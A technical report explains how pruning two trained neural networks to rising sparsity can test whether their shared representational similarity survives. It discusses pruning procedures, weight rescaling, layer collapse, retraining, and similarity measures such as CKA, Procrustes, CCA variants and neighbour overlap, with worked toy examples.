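# Pruning as a Test of Whether Neural Networks Share Representational Structure

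## What the pruning test asks

The pruning test compares two trained neural networks. A researcher deletes a growing share of the parameters from both networks, smallest first, and records at each stage how well each network still does its task and how closely their internal activity still agrees. Sirikova and Chan (2026) introduced the test in *The Triangle of Similarity*, a short study of networks that process images. Separately trained networks often respond to the same pictures in similar ways, and the test is meant to show what that similarity depends on.

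### Weights, activations and geometry

A neural network is made up of layers, each containing many units that do simple calculations. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the last layer gives useful answers, such as the right label for a photograph. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations depend on the input.

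A layer of 500 units produces 500 activations for each photograph the network processes, so a thousand photographs produce a matrix with 1,000 rows, one per photograph, and 500 columns, one per unit. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines this matrix as the layer's representation. The matrix depends on the photographs as well as the network, so any claim about how similar two representations are is a claim about a particular set of inputs.

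Comparing two networks weight by weight is uninformative because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their weights produces a different list of weights that computes exactly the same thing. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared activations instead. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They then searched one network for the closest counterpart of each unit in another. The best-matched units correlated almost perfectly. The worst-matched units had correlations near 0.3 and responded to features that the other network had not learned, at least not in any single unit.

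Two networks can be compared without matching their units. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) first measured how similar each network's activations were for every pair of inputs, which gave a table for each network with one row and one column per input. They then compared the two tables. Because the tables have no entries for individual units, the networks may differ in their weights, the order of their units and even the number of units. If both networks place two photographs of cats close together and far from a photograph of a truck, their geometry matches for those photographs, even if different units represent them. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) summarizes the comparison as a single score between 0 and 1.

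### What pruning is normally for

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero. Sparsity is the fraction of prunable weights that are zero.

Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) traces the practice back to optimal brain damage, a method that estimates how much removing each weight would increase the network's error, then removes the weights with the least effect. This estimate takes too much computation for networks with millions of weights. Later researchers found that a much cruder method works well, in which they repeatedly remove the smallest weights and retrain the rest. Combined with other compression techniques, this method has cut the memory a network needs by a factor of up to 49.

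Some networks can lose most of their connections with little loss of accuracy. In *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026), ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, stays within 0.1 percentage points of its full accuracy with 70% to 85% of its connections removed. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) pruned small networks that recognise handwritten characters. They pruned in 5,000 steps, retraining after each, and could remove up to 98% of the connections with minimal loss of accuracy. Accuracy stayed nearly flat for most of the pruning and then collapsed. They call the sparse network that still works a "computational backbone".

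These figures depend partly on retraining, and Pesce and colleagues report that performance degrades rapidly without it. Still, such results are possible only because trained networks are commonly over-parameterized, meaning they contain far more weights than their task requires. This makes the pruning test interesting, because the similarity between two networks could lie in any part of those weights.

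### The question and its three curves

Suppose two networks have similar geometry on a set of photographs. The similarity may come from a robust core, a structure that each network holds in its larger weights and that remains after pruning removes the small ones. It may instead depend on those surplus small weights and fade as they are removed. Sirikova and Chan describe this second possibility as similarity that is "an artifact of over-parameterization".

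Earlier work gives some reason to expect pruning to make networks either less alike or more alike. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks, which have more units per layer, learn representations more similar to one another than narrower networks do. If extra capacity makes networks more alike, removing some of it might make them less so. But *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found that when a network is very large relative to its training data, many consecutive layers have nearly the same representation, dominated by a single direction of variation. This "block structure" is unique to each network, even when the layers outside it are similar across networks. In this case excess capacity is associated with differences between networks, so removing it might make them more alike. Neither finding settles the question, because both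 concern networks that differed in size from the start of training, whereas pruning deletes small weights from a trained network.

The test follows three quantities as sparsity rises:

- accuracy, for each network separately;
- self-similarity, the similarity between a pruned network and its own unpruned original;
- cross-model similarity, the similarity between the two different networks, both pruned.

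Sirikova and Chan formally describe the test as consisting of accuracy and cross-model similarity. They also plot self-similarity to measure how pruning affects each network on its own.

The test has to include accuracy because similar geometry does not guarantee that a network still works. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports an example, though it involves removing whole layers rather than small weights. After half of the pruning candidates were removed, the language models answered multiple-choice questions at the level of random guessing, but the representations in their remaining layers still scored as highly similar to those in the deep layers of the original models. Two pruned networks could likewise have similar representations even though neither works.

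Self-similarity does not answer the question, although it is easier to mistake for an answer. A toy example with four photographs shows why. The photographs show a black cat sitting, a white cat standing, a black dog standing and a white dog sitting. Network A has a layer with two units. One unit gives +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the other gives +1 for a black coat and −1 for a white one. Network B also has a cat-or-dog unit, but its other unit gives +1 for sitting and −1 for standing. The cat-or-dog distinction is the networks' shared structure, the part of their geometry that they have in common on these photographs. Coat colour is private structure of A, and posture is private structure of B.

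Now let pruning silence one unit in each network. Real pruning is far less tidy, but the arithmetic is exact, and CKA gives these scores:

| State of the networks | Self-similarity of A | Self-similarity of B | Cross-model similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both lose their private unit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Both lose the cat-or-dog unit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

Self-similarity falls by the same amount whether the networks become identical or lose everything they had in common, because it measures how much a network's geometry has changed, not whether the lost part also existed in the other network. Accuracy would distinguish the two outcomes if the task were to separate cats from dogs, but it cannot generally replace a measure of cross-model similarity. Klabunde and colleagues point out that networks with similar outputs can have quite different representations.

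High self-similarity is also expected in any case, because a pruned network has the surviving weights of its original, or at least started from them before any retraining. *Lost in Pruning* (2021) reports that pruned networks behave more like their originals than a separately trained, unpruned network does. Two networks trained from different random weights have no such shared origin, so any similarity between them needs another explanation.

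### Where the test comes from

Around 2020, researchers began to compare the representations of pruned networks with those of their originals in detail, mostly to understand pruning itself. In February of that year, Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues published *On the Similarity between Hidden Layers*, to their knowledge the first in-depth layer-by-layer comparison. On their harder image-classification tasks, the early layers and the fully connected layer near the output remained close to the original, but the layers in between were much less similar. In March, Blakeney, Yan and Zong argued in *Is Pruning Compression?* that the word "compression" is misleading, because their heavily pruned networks often kept similar accuracy while using substantially different representations. By December, Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues had repeated their comparison with more networks and four measures of similarity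 in *Investigating Similarity Metrics for Convolutional Neural Networks*, and found that the results depended critically on the measure.

All three studies retrained the networks as part of pruning, so a change in representation could come from new learning as well as from missing weights. They also examined only self-similarity.

In January 2026, Sirikova and Chan used pruning as a tool to study when different models learn similar concepts, rather than studying pruning itself. The question matters to scientists who use neural networks on medical images or particle-physics data and want to know whether two models have arrived at the same internal mechanism. Sirikova and Chan proposed comparing any pair of models in three ways. The static view compares their representations as they stand. The functional view tests whether the models compute the same thing. If they share an architecture, this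 means blending their weights in varying proportions and checking whether the blends still work; otherwise, it means comparing their predictions. The sparsity view is the pruning test. Sirikova and Chan argued that it was needed because the other two views treat models as fixed objects and miss how the relationship between them changes under stress.

They applied this scheme to convolutional networks, vision transformers and the image-processing parts of models that handle both pictures and text. For two convolutional networks from the ResNet family, they report that the similarity between the networks often holds steady or rises a little under moderate pruning before it declines. They suggest that pruning removes weights specific to each training run and preserves a core that the two networks share.

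### Rival readings of a similarity that survives

That interpretation is plausible. It fits the mixture of common and network-specific features that Li and colleagues found, and the block structure, unique to each network, that Nguyen and colleagues traced to excess capacity. In the toy example above, it corresponds to the row in which both networks lose their private unit. But less interesting explanations could also explain why a cross-model similarity survives pruning.

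Two networks may stay similar after pruning simply because the pruning was mild. According to *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026), when many weights lead into a unit, deleting the smallest 40% of them barely changes the direction of its weight vector. The cosine between the old and new vectors is about 0.98, an angle of roughly 11 degrees, and the deleted weights accounted for less than 4% of the vector's squared length. If pruning barely changes each network, the two will stay about as similar as they were, whether their resemblance is superficial or deep. It is less clear how far this result for a single unit carries over to a deep network, since small distortions can build up from layer to layer.

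Part of the surviving score may also never have been evidence of shared structure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined the popular claim that neural networks converge on a common model of the world as they grow. They showed that common similarity measures can give clearly positive scores to unrelated representations, and that these scores rise as layers get wider relative to the number of inputs. Reporting the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the result further. After they corrected for both effects, most of the convergence shown by measures of overall geometry disappeared, although networks still agreed to a significant degree on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. A similarity score can therefore stay up under pruning merely because pruning does not lower the baseline score that unrelated representations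 would get.

The shared core might also come from the test images themselves. Two black-and-white drawings resemble each other more than either resembles a colour photograph of a beach, even before a network processes them, and networks that receive the same images may both preserve this resemblance. Gröger and colleagues mention earlier work that tries to remove the effect of shared input statistics from similarity scores. A core that came from the images would be real, common to both networks and possibly very robust to pruning, but it would reflect the images more than anything the networks had learned.

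## Pruning two networks so that they can be compared

Sirikova and Chan prune both networks to the same sparsity using global magnitude pruning, which ranks all of a network's prunable weights together by absolute value and zeroes the smallest. The experimenter still has to make several choices, and some of them can change the similarity curve even when the networks' shared structure stays the same.

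### The procedure

For one network and a list of sparsity levels, the steps are:

1. Choose the prunable weights, usually those of the convolutional and fully connected layers and, in a transformer, the attention layers.
2. Pool their absolute values into one list, ignoring which layer each came from.
3. For sparsity s, find the threshold τ such that a fraction s of the list lies at or below it.
4. Keep every weight whose absolute value exceeds τ and set the others to zero.
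5. Record the accuracy and the representations, restore the original weights, and return to step 3 for the next s.

In *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning*, Alvarez (2024) writes steps 3 and 4 as a single rule that sets τ to the s-quantile of the absolute weights. The second network goes through the same steps with its own threshold.

Without retraining, the ranking of the weights never changes, so every weight removed at 40% sparsity is also removed at 60%. Pruning an already pruned network further would therefore give the same result as starting again from the original, provided that s is always measured relative to the original number of weights. Starting from the original avoids the common mistake of assuming that two successive cuts of 20% leave 60% of the weights, when they leave 64%. It also prevents a correction made at one sparsity level, such as a repair of the activations,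 from carrying over to the next.

Most researchers exempt biases, the constants that units add to their sums, from pruning. They also exempt the parameters of normalization layers, which bring activations to a standard mean and spread and then apply a learned scale and shift. *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2020) leaves both kinds unpruned. *WoodFisher* (2020) does the same and excludes them from the sparsity it reports. These parameters are few, and zeroing a single normalization scale can stop a whole channel from carrying information.

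The exemption slightly changes what a sparsity figure means. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) prunes a small convolutional network that detects attacks on internet-connected devices. Of its 29,730 parameters, 29,120 are prunable, so removing 80% of the prunable weights removes 78.4% of all parameters. Exempting a whole layer can have a much larger effect. If this network's final layer, with 4,352 weights, were also exempt, "80% sparsity" would mean removing only 67% of all parameters. Sirikova and Chan do not list their exemptions, so their sparsity levels are hard to reproduce exactly.

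### Why the scale of the weights matters

An example network has three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Its first layer has six weights, with magnitudes 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Its second layer has four, with magnitudes 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05. The hidden units are ReLUs, which replace negative sums with zero.

Pruning half of the weights globally removes the five smallest. These include all of layer 2, so the outputs are cut off from the inputs. Pruning half of each layer also removes five weights but leaves two in layer 2.

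Suppose we now divide every weight and bias in layer 1 by 3 and multiply every weight in layer 2 by 3. Each ReLU receives a third of its former sum and produces a third of its former activation. The larger weights in layer 2 cancel this reduction, so the network gives the same outputs for every input. But the magnitudes in layer 1 are now 0.30, 0.20, 0.17, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07, and those in layer 2 are 0.45, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.15. Global pruning now removes four weights from layer 1 and one from layer 2. The table identifies each weight by its original magnitude.

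| Pruning rule, half of all weights | Deleted from layer 1 | Deleted from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global, original scale | 0.2 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Global, after rescaling | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Per layer, either scale | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.10, 0.05 |

Suppose the pruning test compares the original network with its rescaled copy. The two compute the same function, and CKA gives their hidden layers a similarity of exactly 1 because it ignores a uniform change of scale. Neither has any private structure. After global pruning to 50%, one hidden layer keeps five of its six incoming weights and the other keeps two, so their similarity will generally fall. Someone who saw only the curve might conclude that the resemblance had been fragile. The test therefore depends on how a network's weights encode its function, as well as on the function itself.

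Per-layer pruning is unaffected in this example only because the whole layer was rescaled by the same factor. Units can also be rescaled individually, which *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines as multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. Using different factors for different units can change the ranking of weights within a layer too. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that separate rescalings can also arbitrarily reorder a ranking of units by how much their activations vary.

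The effect can be large in a real network. In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and rescaled its channels by factors drawn at random from 1, 128 and 4,096, without changing what it computed. They pruned the network globally with and without the rescaling, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in the original training run, and retrained. At 20% sparsity the rescaling made almost no difference. At 40% it lowered the final accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%, and at 80% from 66.5% to 15.8%. Since the surviving weights returned to the same early values in both cases, the difference came from which weights the pruning had deleted. The factors are far more extreme than ordinary training is likely to produce, so the experiment doesn't show how large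 the effect usually is.

*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a simple fully connected network learns in very small steps, the sum of squared weights changes at the same rate in every layer. Two networks with the same design and training recipe should therefore end up with similar relative scales across their layers, and a global threshold should affect them in similar places.

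That reassurance does not extend to comparisons across architectures. A normalization layer cancels the overall scale of the weights directly before it, so training can set that scale for reasons unrelated to what the weights compute. In a transformer's attention layer, multiplying the query weights by any factor and dividing the key weights by the same factor leaves the attention scores unchanged. Comparing a convolutional network with a transformer therefore involves two different sets of arbitrary scales.

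One remedy is to prune by a score that rescaling does not change. Gonon and colleagues consider every path from the inputs to the outputs that passes through a given weight, multiply the absolute weights along each path, and add up the products. Rescaling leaves each product unchanged. On the original ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity, pruning by this score gave 66.0% accuracy, against 66.5% for ordinary magnitude pruning. Their theory does not cover attention, so the score does not help with transformers. A cruder check is to rescale one of the two networks by modest random factors that preserve its function, and then run the test again. If the cross-model curve changes a lot, it gives little evidence about the functions the networks compute.

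### Layer collapse

In the worked example, global pruning emptied layer 2 with the fourth deletion, while most of layer 1 remained. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse: pruning removes every weight in one layer although prunable weights remain elsewhere. A network with N weights in L layers could in principle lose N − L weights and keep one per layer, so the ten-weight network could have lost eight.

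In a network without skip connections (links that carry activations past a layer), collapse makes every later layer produce the same activations for all inputs. CKA is undefined for those layers because their activations don't vary. The layers before the collapsed one may still score as highly similar, so the average CKA over early layers can be high even when the network no longer works.

Tanaka and colleagues studied collapse mainly in networks pruned before training. In those networks, magnitude pruning emptied the widest layers first, because common initialization schemes give wide layers smaller weights. Their method, SynFlow, scores each weight by the products of weight magnitudes along the paths through it, much as the rescaling-invariant score does. It prunes in 100 rounds and recalculates the scores after each. As a layer shrinks, each remaining weight carries a larger share of the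 total, so its score rises and it is less likely to be pruned. With enough rounds, SynFlow provably never empties a layer unless that is unavoidable.

Lee and colleagues proposed a simpler score for trained networks, LAMP. It divides each squared weight by the sum of the squares of that weight and all larger weights in the same layer. The largest weight in every layer scores 1, the maximum, so each layer keeps at least one weight. Multiplying every weight in a layer by the same nonzero constant leaves the scores unchanged. In the worked example, LAMP deletes four weights from layer 1 and one from layer 2, both before and after the rescaling. Rescaling individual units separately can still change which weights are deleted.

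Other protections are cruder. Biswas reports that Gupta and colleagues prevent collapse by setting a minimum number of weights that each layer must keep. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) leaves the first convolutional layer unpruned and prunes the last layer to only 80% sparsity. Any of these rules could work in the pruning test, as long as both networks get the same one.

### Where global pruning removes weights

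Published figures for trained convolutional networks show very uneven sparsity but no collapse at the levels the test is likely to use. *WoodFisher* lists the sparsity of individual layers in a ResNet-50 after global magnitude pruning. A selection:

| Layer of ResNet-50 | Weights | At 80% overall | At 90% overall | At 98% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 9,408 | 37.6% | 45.7% | 60.1% |
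| First convolution of stage 1 | 4,096 | 49.1% | 60.7% | 77.8% |
| First convolution of stage 3 | 131,072 | 63.5% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| Shortcut convolution of stage 2 | 131,072 | 81.2% | 89.7% | 97.2% |
| Shortcut convolution of stage 3 | 524,288 | 87.3% | 94.4% | 99.0% |

Larger layers tend to lose a larger share of their weights, but size is not the only factor. Two layers in the table have the same number of weights, yet the shares they lose differ by almost 18 percentage points at 80% overall sparsity. The sparsity levels match those of *WoodFisher*'s gradual pruning runs, in which training continued between cuts. A single cut without retraining could distribute the removed weights differently across layers.

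VGG-16, an older convolutional network without skip connections, shows a partly different pattern. *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019) pruned it globally to 94.19% sparsity in one round. Its widest layers were heavily pruned, but the network kept more than 91% accuracy after retraining. Lee and colleagues found that global pruning left much of VGG-16's last layer intact but quickly removed weights from its first convolution, whereas ResNet-50's first convolution was among its least pruned layers. Corresponding layers of two convolutional networks may therefore have lost very different shares of their weights at the same overall sparsity.

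Layer-by-layer figures of this kind are scarcer for vision transformers. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) reports only accuracy. It sets each layer's sparsity by a global rule but picks the individual weights with Wanda, which also considers the size of the activations that each weight receives. As sparsity rises over three levels, the accuracy of ViT-B falls from 66.8% to 8.1%, while that of DeiT-B falls only from 79.9% to 57.0%. The two models have the same architecture but were trained differently, so pruning can harm two transformers unequally even when they share a design. Anyone who runs the test on transformers should report each layer's sparsity alongside the similarity scores.

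### One threshold or one per layer

The main argument for a global threshold is that it keeps small layers from becoming bottlenecks. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) chose it for their deeper networks because the layers of VGG-19 range from 1,728 weights to 2.35 million. They suspected that removing the same fraction of weights from every layer would leave the smallest layers with too few to pass on the information later layers need.

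Biswas gives an example of this in the intrusion detector, whose first layer has 192 weights. Per-layer pruning at 80% leaves 38 of them, and almost half of the layer's 64 filters lose every incoming weight. After fine-tuning, the average per-class score (macro-F1) falls from 0.542 to 0.271. The drop is only 0.013 with global pruning at the same overall sparsity, or when those 192 weights are left unpruned. In a similarity test, a bottleneck like this would damage the representation of every later layer, so the result would depend more on one tiny layer than on what the networks had learned.

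Per-layer pruning makes the comparison easier to interpret than a global threshold does. If the tenth layers of two networks are compared at 60% sparsity, each has lost 60% of its weights. Under a global threshold, one might have lost 45% and the other 75%. Per-layer pruning is also unaffected by changes in the scale of whole layers, which matters when the architectures differ.

Global pruning is the better default for two networks with the same design and training recipe, because their scales should be similar and global pruning protects small layers. For different architectures, a second run with LAMP, or with per-layer pruning that exempts the first layer, is useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the pruning rule.

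### Whether to retrain

"One-shot" has two meanings in the pruning literature. Alvarez uses it to mean a single cut with no retraining, as does this report. Frankle and Carbin, and Lee and colleagues, use it to mean a single cut followed by retraining, so their one-shot results do not show how a network behaves after pruning without retraining.

Ansuini and colleagues describe the main ways to retrain a pruned network. Fine-tuning continues from the surviving weights at the low learning rate with which training ended. Learning-rate rewinding also starts from those weights but repeats the original learning-rate schedule. Weight rewinding returns the surviving weights to their values at or near the start of training and trains them again. Iterative pruning alternates small cuts with retraining. Ansuini and colleagues removed 20% of the surviving weights in each of 20 rounds and reached a sparsity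 of about 98.5%.

Retraining keeps networks working at higher sparsity and can also compensate for a poor pruning rule. When Lee and colleagues pruned VGG-16 to 1.15% of its weights, making many cuts instead of one raised accuracy by 41.62 percentage points under uniform per-layer pruning, but by only 1.09 points under LAMP. These benefits are usually reason enough for engineers to retrain.

Retraining after pruning changes what the test measures. The two networks probably became alike because they learned from similar data, and retraining exposes both to that data again. If pruning destroys a shared feature, both networks may relearn it with their remaining weights, and their similarity will recover. That would be evidence that sparse networks can learn the feature, but not that the original networks held it in their large weights, which the idea of a robust core requires.

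Weight rewinding takes this furthest, because it discards nearly everything the surviving weights had learned. But the starting values and the choice of surviving weights both still carry something over from the first run. Frankle and Carbin rewound a small digit classifier and kept its original accuracy with as little as 3.6% of its weights. When they gave the same sparse networks new random starting weights, accuracy began to drop with 21.1% of the weights remaining. Two rewound networks may therefore agree partly because of what they kept from their first runs.

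Pruning once, without retraining, is the right main procedure for testing what the existing weights support. However, networks pruned this way fail after less pruning than they would with retraining, sometimes because their activations have shrunk rather than because the information is gone. A second experiment with retraining can also test whether sparse networks arrive at the same representation again, but the two curves should be labeled separately.

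### Equal sparsity or equal accuracy loss

Sirikova and Chan prune both networks to the same sparsity. This is simple, needs no labels and works for networks that are not classifiers. But the same sparsity can damage one network much more than another. *WoodFisher* tests a pruning method of the same name, which estimates how much each deletion will increase the error. When the method removed half the weights in one step without retraining, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to about 73.7%, while that of MobileNetV1, a network designed to be small, fell from 71.8% to about 32%. Global magnitude pruning did worse on both. A low similarity between these two networks at 50% sparsity would mostly reflect the damage to MobileNetV1.

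The alternative is to match the networks by accuracy loss, for example by pruning each until its accuracy has fallen by five percentage points. In Alvarez's method, the user sets a tolerated loss and a confidence level, and a series of statistical tests on held-out data finds the highest sparsity that stays within the tolerance. The loss can be how often the pruned network's predictions differ from the original's, which requires no labels.

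Matching by accuracy also has problems. Accuracy often stays flat over a long range of sparsity, so many sparsity levels match equally well. Measured accuracy is also noisy. Sirikova and Chan use 2,000 test images in their pruning experiments, which gives an accuracy near 70% a standard error of about one percentage point. Two networks can also lose the same amount of accuracy for different reasons, such as when the last layer fails in one and the hidden representations change in the other.

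Comparing the networks at both equal sparsity and equal accuracy loss takes little computation. With ten sparsity levels per network, a researcher needs 20 passes over the images, one for each pruned network, and can then calculate the similarity for all 100 pairings. These include the pairs with equal sparsity and the pairs with equal accuracy loss. If similarity drops across the pairs with equal sparsity but not across those with equal accuracy loss, a likely explanation is that pruning damaged one network more than the other.

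### Spacing the sparsity levels

Equal increases in sparsity can do different amounts of damage because they remove different shares of the remaining weights. Going from 10% to 15% sparsity removes about one in eighteen of the remaining weights, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Iterative pruning can account for this by removing a fixed share of the remaining weights in each round. Removing 20% each time gives sparsities of 20%, 36%, 48.8% and so on, in ever smaller steps. This spacing suits retrained networks, which often keep working until very few weights are left.

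Networks pruned in a single cut can fail much earlier. In the *WoodFisher* experiment, MobileNetV1 had about 68% accuracy at 30% sparsity and less than half of that at 50%. A test that measured only those two levels would miss the decline between them, along with any brief rise in cross-model similarity. Alvarez uses a grid of 100 levels, one percentage point apart. A first pass in steps of five points is usually enough to locate the decline. The researcher can then add finer levels there and stop once both networks' accuracy has fallen to chance.

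## Choosing the inputs, the layers and the similarity measure

At each sparsity level, the pruning test reduces two matrices of activations to one similarity score. That score depends on the formula, the images and the layers, so changing any of these can produce a different curve from the same pruned networks.

### Linear CKA

Let X be network A's representation and Y network B's, with the same images in the same order and each column's mean subtracted. Linear CKA, the version that Kornblith and colleagues use by default, is

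CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator multiplies every unit of A with every unit of B across the images, then squares and adds up the results. This gives the same number as multiplying the two tables of image-by-image similarities entry by entry, but it often takes less computation. With 10,000 images and 512 units per layer, each table has 100 million entries, while YᵀX has about 262,000.

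Rotating a representation in its space of activations leaves CKA unchanged, and so does multiplying it by a constant. Stretching some directions more than others changes the score, sometimes a great deal. The four photographs from the earlier toy example (black cat sitting, white cat standing, black dog standing, white dog sitting) show how much. Three patterns describe them:

- u1 = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), cat or dog;
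- u2 = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), black or white;
- u3 = ½(1, −1, −1, 1), sitting or standing.

Each pattern has mean zero and length 1, and any two are at right angles. Network A has two units, with activations a·u1 and u2. Network B has a·u1 and u3. The number a sets how strongly both networks respond to species compared with coat or posture.

XᵀX and YᵀY are both diagonal, with entries a² and 1, so each has norm √(a⁴ + 1). The only nonzero entry of YᵀX is a², which comes from the shared species unit. Therefore

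CKA = a⁴ / (a⁴ + 1)

The score is 0.5 at a = 1, 0.941 at a = 2 and 0.988 at a = 3. The networks' second directions are uncorrelated at all three values of a. At a = 3 they hold 10% of each network's variance, but the lack of correlation between them lowers the score by only 0.012.

Kornblith and colleagues explain that this happens because CKA compares every principal direction of one representation with every principal direction of the other, and weights each comparison by the product of the two variances. At a = 3 the species direction has nine times the variance of the other direction, so it gets 81 times the weight.

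Real networks resemble this example to some extent. Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and found that they mainly shared the directions with the most variance. In a 64-unit layer near the output, they shared about ten dimensions. High CKA is therefore good evidence that two networks share their dominant directions, but weak evidence about the rest.

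*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) reports a similar gap when comparing image models with language models that read captions of the same images. Their agreement was 83% to 92% of the level between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by the ranking of all pairwise distances.

### Procrustes and canonical correlation

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives it as

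d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2N)

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and N is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The second form also works when the layers have different numbers of units. If both matrices are first scaled to norm 1, the distance ignores overall scale as well as rotation, and N itself serves as a similarity between 0 and 1. Without that scaling, the distance would also count any shrinkage of the activations after pruning as dissimilarity.

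In the four-photograph example, N is a²/(a² + 1). At a = 3, N is 0.9 and CKA is 0.988. Procrustes weights the species direction by its variance, while CKA weights it by the square of its variance. A dominant shared direction is therefore one possible reason for the two measures to disagree. Sirikova and Chan found that they disagreed markedly for 4 of 21 pairs of models.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives no weight to variance at all. It finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most highly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual score is the mean of these correlations:

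CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

where p is the number of units in the smaller layer. In the example the correlations are 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5 whatever the value of a.

CCA ignores any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others. The argument for ignoring such maps is that the next layer's weights could undo them, so the network could still compute the same thing. Kornblith and colleagues object that networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on their high-variance directions, yet CCA gives the same score whether two networks agree only on those or only on low-variance ones. They also point out that if a layer has at least as many units as there are images, an invertible linear map can generally turn any representation into any other, so every comparison gets a perfect score. The last stage of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels,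 more than the 2,000 images in Sirikova and Chan's pruning experiments. CCA would have been useless for that stage, but they used CKA and Procrustes.

Two variants of CCA take variance into account. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the weakest directions, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then averages the correlations. In the example, the SVCCA score stays at 0.5 until a reaches about 9.95, when the second direction of each network is discarded and the score jumps to 1. A pruning curve could jump in the same way when a direction crosses the threshold.

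Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is A's i-th canonical direction, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ holds the activations of A's unit j. The weights αᵢ sum to 1. The example gives a/(a + 1), or 0.75 when a = 3. Taking the weights from B instead of A, or rotating A's representation, can change the score.

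Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced this weighting because the plain mean gave too much influence to directions that seemed unimportant. Many canonical correlations kept changing after a network's performance had settled, which suggested that those directions were noise. In artificial data with a known shared part, the plain mean underestimated the similarity as they added unshared dimensions, while PWCCA stayed fairly steady. This steadiness is useful if the unshared dimensions are noise, but in the pruning test they may be structure that only one network has, in which case PWCCA will understate the effect of removing them.

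### Neighbourhood overlap

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used a measure based on nearest neighbours to argue that models are converging. For each image i, it lists the k closest other images in each network and calculates what fraction of the two lists coincides. Averaged over n images, this is

overlap = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out, the score depends only on which images are neighbours and not on how far apart they are. It ignores rotation, overall scale and any other distortion that leaves the lists unchanged. One network could place cats near dogs and another could place them near trucks, and the two would still get a perfect score if every photograph kept the same close neighbours.

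The choice of k determines how fine the comparison is. In the example with a = 3, each photograph's nearest neighbour in both networks is the other photograph of the same species, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1. At k = 2, the second neighbour depends on coat in A and on posture in B, so the overlap falls to 0.5. At k = 3 it must be 1, because there are only three other photographs.

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scale | Ignores any invertible linear map | Score at a = 1 | Score at a = 3 |
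|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.5 | 0.988 |
| Procrustes similarity N, both matrices scaled to norm 1 | yes | yes | no | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same directions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.5 | 0.5 |

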